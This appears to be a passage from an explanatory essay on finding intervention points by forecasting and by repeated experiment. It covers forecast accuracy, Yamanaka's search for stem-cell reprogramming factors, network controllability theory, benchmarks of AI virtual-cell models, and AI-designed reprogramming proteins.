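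Experts sometimes forecast better than this. In 2018 Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking and spacing. Those incentives ranged from no payment to fairly generous payment, so many of the differences were easy to guess. The gym programmes were harder to tell apart because they were all plausible ideas from specialists. Random variation also limits the correlation. If half of the variation in measured effects is noise, even someone who forecast the true effects perfectly would reach only about 0.71.

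Language models show a similar pattern. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4, released the year before, to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters. They were just as accurate for unpublished experiments, which the model couldn't have seen in training. But GPT-4 tended to overestimate the effects, and it was considerably less accurate on a set of megastudies, especially those that measured what people did outside a survey.

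The correlation determines how much of the search a forecaster can do without experiments. Suppose that an agent has 50 possible messages whose true effects follow a bell curve, and that it uses the one with the best forecast:

| Correlation between forecasts and true effects | Expected effect of the chosen message, in standard deviations above the average message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 |
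| 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.2 |

An agent that forecast as well as GPT-4 did on surveys would get most of the gain possible with perfect forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, it would get less than a third of that gain and would do better to test the messages. The gym study needed about a thousand people and four weeks for each programme. A large website can test messages on that many visitors in minutes, so its operator needs much less skill at forecasting to find one that works.

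## Living cells: finding switches by repeated experiment

A human cell has about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins, and many of those proteins switch other genes on or off. Biologists can't yet reliably predict how this network will respond to a change in one part. But they have found small changes that turn one type of cell into another, mostly by trying many and keeping those that worked.

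A skin cell and a nerve cell from the same person have almost the same DNA but differ in which genes are active. This depends largely on transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of particular genes. Some of them are leverage points. The review *Induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)* describes experiments in which extra C/EBP, a family of transcription factors, turned one type of immune cell into another. A harder goal was to make an ordinary body cell pluripotent, meaning able to become any type of cell in the body, like the stem cells of an early embryo.

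### From 24 genes to four

Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University achieved this in 2006 with mouse fibroblasts, cells found in skin and other connective tissue. They guessed that the genes that keep embryonic stem cells pluripotent might also make other cells pluripotent, and chose 24 candidates. To detect success, they used a reporter system that *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells and Periodontal Regeneration* calls Fbx15-Neo. It made cells resistant to a drug if they switched on Fbx15, a gene that is active in embryonic stem cells but not in fibroblasts. When Takahashi and Yamanaka added the drug, the unchanged fibroblasts died.

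They then searched by leaving out one gene at a time:

| Genes added | Combinations tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 24 alone | 24 | No surviving colonies |
| All 24 | 1 | Some colonies like embryonic stem cells |
| All but one of the 24 | 24 | Leaving out any of 10 genes delayed or reduced the colonies |
| Those 10 | 1 | More colonies than with all 24 |
| All but one of the 10 | 10 | Four genes mattered most |
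| Those four | 1 | Colonies like embryonic stem cells |

The four genes were *Oct3/4*, *Sox2*, *Klf4* and *c-Myc*. Takahashi and Yamanaka found them by testing 61 combinations, although there are 10,626 ways to choose four genes from 24 and nearly 17 million ways to choose any number of them.

They could not have built up the set by adding the most effective gene first, because no gene produced a colony alone. Leaving genes out works if the full set succeeds and the unnecessary genes do little harm. Each round takes one test per gene, plus one to check the remaining genes together. That last test is important because two genes may replace each other, in which case leaving out either one would make no difference but leaving out both would ruin the result.

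Choosing the candidates narrowed the search even more than the elimination did. There are about 6.7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose four genes from 20,000, and limiting the choice to 24 candidates left about one in 600 billion of them. If the list had lacked *Oct3/4*, the experiment would probably have failed without showing what was missing.

The four genes are not the only combination that works. *Patient-Specific Pluripotent Stem Cells in Neurological Diseases* recounts that, a year later, Yamanaka's group reprogrammed human cells with the same four, while James Thomson's group used *OCT4*, *SOX2*, *NANOG* and *LIN28*. *Nanog* had been among the original 24 genes, but Yamanaka's group had eliminated it. According to *Betwixt Mine Eye and Heart a League Is Took*, later researchers found conditions in which *SOX2*, *KLF4* or *c-MYC* is unnecessary.

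The choice of reporter also determined which cells the search could find. *Nonviral Methods for Inducing Pluripotency to Cells* notes that the first reprogrammed cells had lower levels of pluripotency markers, the gene products typical of stem cells, than true embryonic stem cells. They also could not pass their genes on to a new generation of mice. Yamanaka's group solved this second problem in 2007 by selecting for *Nanog* activity instead of Fbx15 activity. A cell that survived the drug was still not necessarily safe for a patient. *An Alternative Cell Therapy for Cancers* points out that *c-Myc* and *Klf4* can both promote tumours.

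### Why the search needed no model of the cell

Unlike anyone trying to weaken a hurricane, Takahashi and Yamanaka could test many combinations side by side, each on a huge number of cells. Repetition mattered because reprogramming usually fails. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1 per cent of cells typically convert with the standard four factors. In a dish of 100,000 cells that is fewer than 100, but a drug that kills the others makes even a few successes easy to see.

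The search also worked because cell types are stable states. A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose that a protein switches on its own gene, and that the amount of protein, x, changes at the rate

dx/dt = 2.5x²/(1 + x²) − x

The first term is production and the second is breakdown. The two are equal when x is 0, 0.5 or 2, but the middle value is unstable:

| Amount after a push | Production | Breakdown | What happens next |
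|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Falls to 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.60 | Rises to 2 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | Rises to 2 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 4.00 | Falls to 2 |

Any push that raises the protein from 0 to above 0.5 leads to the same final amount, and the protein stays at that level after the push ends. The experimenter therefore doesn't need an exact dose or measurement. Small errors shrink near a stable state, unlike in a chaotic system. A reprogrammed cell needs no further nudges because its own gene activity keeps it in its new state.

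Stability also makes most small interventions useless. A push to 0.4 has no lasting effect in this model, and real cells recover from most disturbances too. A real cell has thousands of interacting quantities instead of one, but stability still helps explain why different sets of genes can lead to the same type of cell.

### What a wiring diagram shows

An agent might hope to calculate the leverage points from a diagram of which genes affect which others. In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási published a similar method for networks in general. It calculates the minimum number of nodes that must receive outside signals to steer the whole network from any state to any other.

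They assumed that the network behaves linearly, so that each node changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of the nodes that affect it:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the states of the nodes, A contains the strengths of the links, u is the set of outside signals, and B specifies which nodes receive them. Engineers already had a test for whether such a system is controllable, but it requires every number in A and B. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) notes that people often don't know these numbers. Liu and colleagues showed that, for almost all possible strengths, the pattern of links is enough to determine whether the system is controllable.

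Their method selects as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Any node that no selected link points to is a driver node and needs its own signal. In a chain A → B → C, the method selects both links, so only A needs a signal. If A instead points to both B and C, the method can select only one link, because both start at A. Then A and one of the other two need signals. Without the second signal, A would always push B and C in a fixed proportion, so nobody could set them independently.

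A computer can do this without trying every combination of nodes. According to *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014), the time grows in proportion to the number of links times the square root of the number of nodes. For 10,000 nodes and 100,000 links, that is around ten million steps, which takes a second or less.

Liu and colleagues calculated that controlling a typical gene network requires driving about 80 per cent of its nodes. Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert objected that Yamanaka had reprogrammed cells with four genes. The two results are compatible because full control means being able to produce any pattern of gene activity, including patterns that no living cell has, while Yamanaka only needed to reach one stable state. Liu's linear model can't represent several separate stable states, so it leaves out the property that made Yamanaka's search easier.

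The wiring also doesn't show which nodes matter most. Liu and colleagues found that driver nodes tend not to be the hubs, the nodes with the most links. But a network usually has several equally small sets of driver nodes, and *Structure controllability of complex network based on preferential matching* (2013) found some consisting mainly of nodes with many links. *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks* (2019) found that some nodes belong to all of a network's equally small sets and others to very few.

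Even the number of drivers depends on which links the diagram includes. Proteins break down, so the amount of each one affects its own rate of change, which a diagram can show as a link from each node to itself. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that if the diagram includes all these links, the theory requires only one signal, although that signal may have to connect to every node.

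The diagram also doesn't show how much effort it takes to control the system. Suppose six nodes form a chain and each passes on a tenth of any change to the next. To change the last node by one unit, you would then have to change the first by 100,000. If each node passed on the whole change, one unit would be enough, but the diagram would look the same.

A wiring diagram can be more useful if the agent only wants to reach stable states. In 2018 Kenji Kobayashi and colleagues applied a different theory to a network of 92 factors that determines cell types in sea squirt embryos, and identified five genes that together interrupt all the network's feedback loops. By controlling those five in real embryos, they reproduced the gene activity of six of the seven tissues they studied. If each gene is either on or off, five genes give only 32 combinations to test. But biologists first needed many experiments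 to work out the wiring, and they know the wiring of most human cells much less completely.

### Predicting what a changed gene will do

An agent with an accurate model of the cell could test combinations on a computer instead of in dishes. Many research groups are trying to build such "virtual cells" with AI. They train their models on experiments in which biologists raise or lower the activity of one gene and then measure the activity of thousands of others in each cell.

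Several of these models are foundation models, which learn from data on millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a particular task. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. The first dataset came from a line of leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The researchers measured the distance between predicted and actual activity across the 1,000 most active genes.

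They compared the models with a rule that adds the two genes' separate effects. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and gene B raises it by 1, the rule predicts that together they raise it by 3. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

They also tested whether the models could find the exceptions, where a pair's effect differs from the sum. These made up about 4 per cent of the cases in the full dataset. No model was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change from untreated cells. The models rarely predicted synergy, where two genes together do more than the sum of their separate effects, and when they did, they were usually wrong. This failure matters more for intervention search than the average error does. An additive rule predicts most pairs well but by definition can't find synergy, and Yamanaka's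 genes produced colonies only in combination.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three more datasets from two cell lines to test predictions for single genes missing from the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average response to the other gene changes. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on gene changes in another cell line. Experiments that changed genes were therefore more useful for training than much larger collections of data on undisturbed cells.

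### A dispute about measurement

Some researchers replied that the measures were partly at fault. Suppose changing one gene alters 30 of 1,000 others by one unit each. A model that predicts no change has a total squared error of 30. A second model identifies all 30 altered genes but is off by 0.2 units on every gene, so its total is 1,000 × 0.2², or 40. The second model gets a worse score although it is much more useful.

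*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tested how well 13 measures distinguished good predictions from uninformative ones on 14 datasets, and found that common measures often did this poorly. On the better measures, deep-learning models beat the average response and the linear baselines, and in some cases even the additive rule.

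Other common measures can be misleading too. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that copy one prediction many times and treat the copies as separate cells. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this makes the evidence for an effect look about 7.6 times as strong, although the copies add no information. The paper also compares eight methods on six datasets, taking this problem into account. A random forest, a fairly simple machine-learning method, did best overall, using biologists' existing descriptions of what each gene does.

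Larger comparisons in 2026 found that the models were good at predicting the general pattern of gene activity but poor at predicting the effects specific to a particular change. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including three simple baselines, on new pairs of genes. Even when both genes had appeared separately in the training data, every model correctly identified, on average, fewer than 10 of the 50 most affected genes. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets and found that foundation models underestimated synergy and that no method consistently carried over from one cell type to another.

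The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a contest on that last problem. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (Arc Institute, 2026) explains that entrants saw only undisturbed cells from each test cell line and had to predict what would happen if biologists reduced the activity of particular genes. The final test covered 300 genes in three cell lines.

DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results of the Arc virtual cell competition, says the top five teams all started from experiments on other cells and adjusted the results to fit the new ones. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, helped by its own large collection of experiments. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, using 222 public datasets. The leading models predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines, with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89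 compared with 0.55 in the real experiments. In a preliminary round, the winning model typically predicted that about 500 genes would change significantly, when the true number was usually between 22 and 44.

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind and its academic partners reported better results with CellGemma, a language model trained on 564 million cell profiles (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*). The model predicts how a cell's response differs from the average response, so it can't score well by repeating the average. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49 per cent of the signal that its developers judged achievable, compared with 33 per cent for the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

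The team then used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that might increase the protein GPNMB in thyroid cancer cells. CAR T cells are immune cells that doctors modify to attack cancer cells carrying a particular protein, but some thyroid cancer cells carry too little GPNMB for this to work. In laboratory tests, some compounds absent from the training data increased GPNMB and also helped CAR T cells kill the cancer cells. The effects varied between cell lines, so a prediction about one patient's tumour would still need testing.

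### An AI redesign of Yamanaka's factors

AI has also improved the reprogramming factors themselves. OpenAI worked with Retro Biosciences, a biotechnology company in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor. They used GPT-4b micro, a small language model trained mostly on protein sequences, to generate new versions of the proteins SOX2 and KLF4, which are 317 and 513 amino acids long. OpenAI estimates that there are around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible variants. Conventional searches change only a few amino acids at a time, so they explore a tiny fraction of these.

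Retro's scientists tested the suggestions in human fibroblasts. More than 30 per cent of the new SOX2 proteins produced more of the pluripotency markers than natural SOX2 did, although they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. Conventional screens typically succeed less than 10 per cent of the time. For KLF4, nearly half the suggestions improved on the best mixtures from the SOX2 test. If each attempt is independent, these rates greatly reduce the work needed:

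| Share of suggestions that work | Tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 30 per cent | 9 |
| 50 per cent | 5 |

Combining the best versions of both proteins raised the markers to more than 50 times the level reached with the natural factors, though this doesn't mean that 50 times as many cells became stem cells. In another test, on cells from three donors aged over 50, more than 30 per cent of the cells began producing key markers within seven days. The researchers also grew stem cells with normal chromosomes and showed that these could develop into all three basic tissue layers of an embryo.

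Yamanaka's experiments had already shown which genes to change. GPT-4b micro found better versions of two known switches without a model of the whole cell, and laboratory tests then showed which designs worked.

Searching this way is much harder in patients. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* notes that about 90 per cent of drugs fail in clinical trials, because they don't work well enough or have unintended effects. A laboratory can throw away a failed dish and start another the same day, but a clinical trial can take years, and some harms appear only after it ends.
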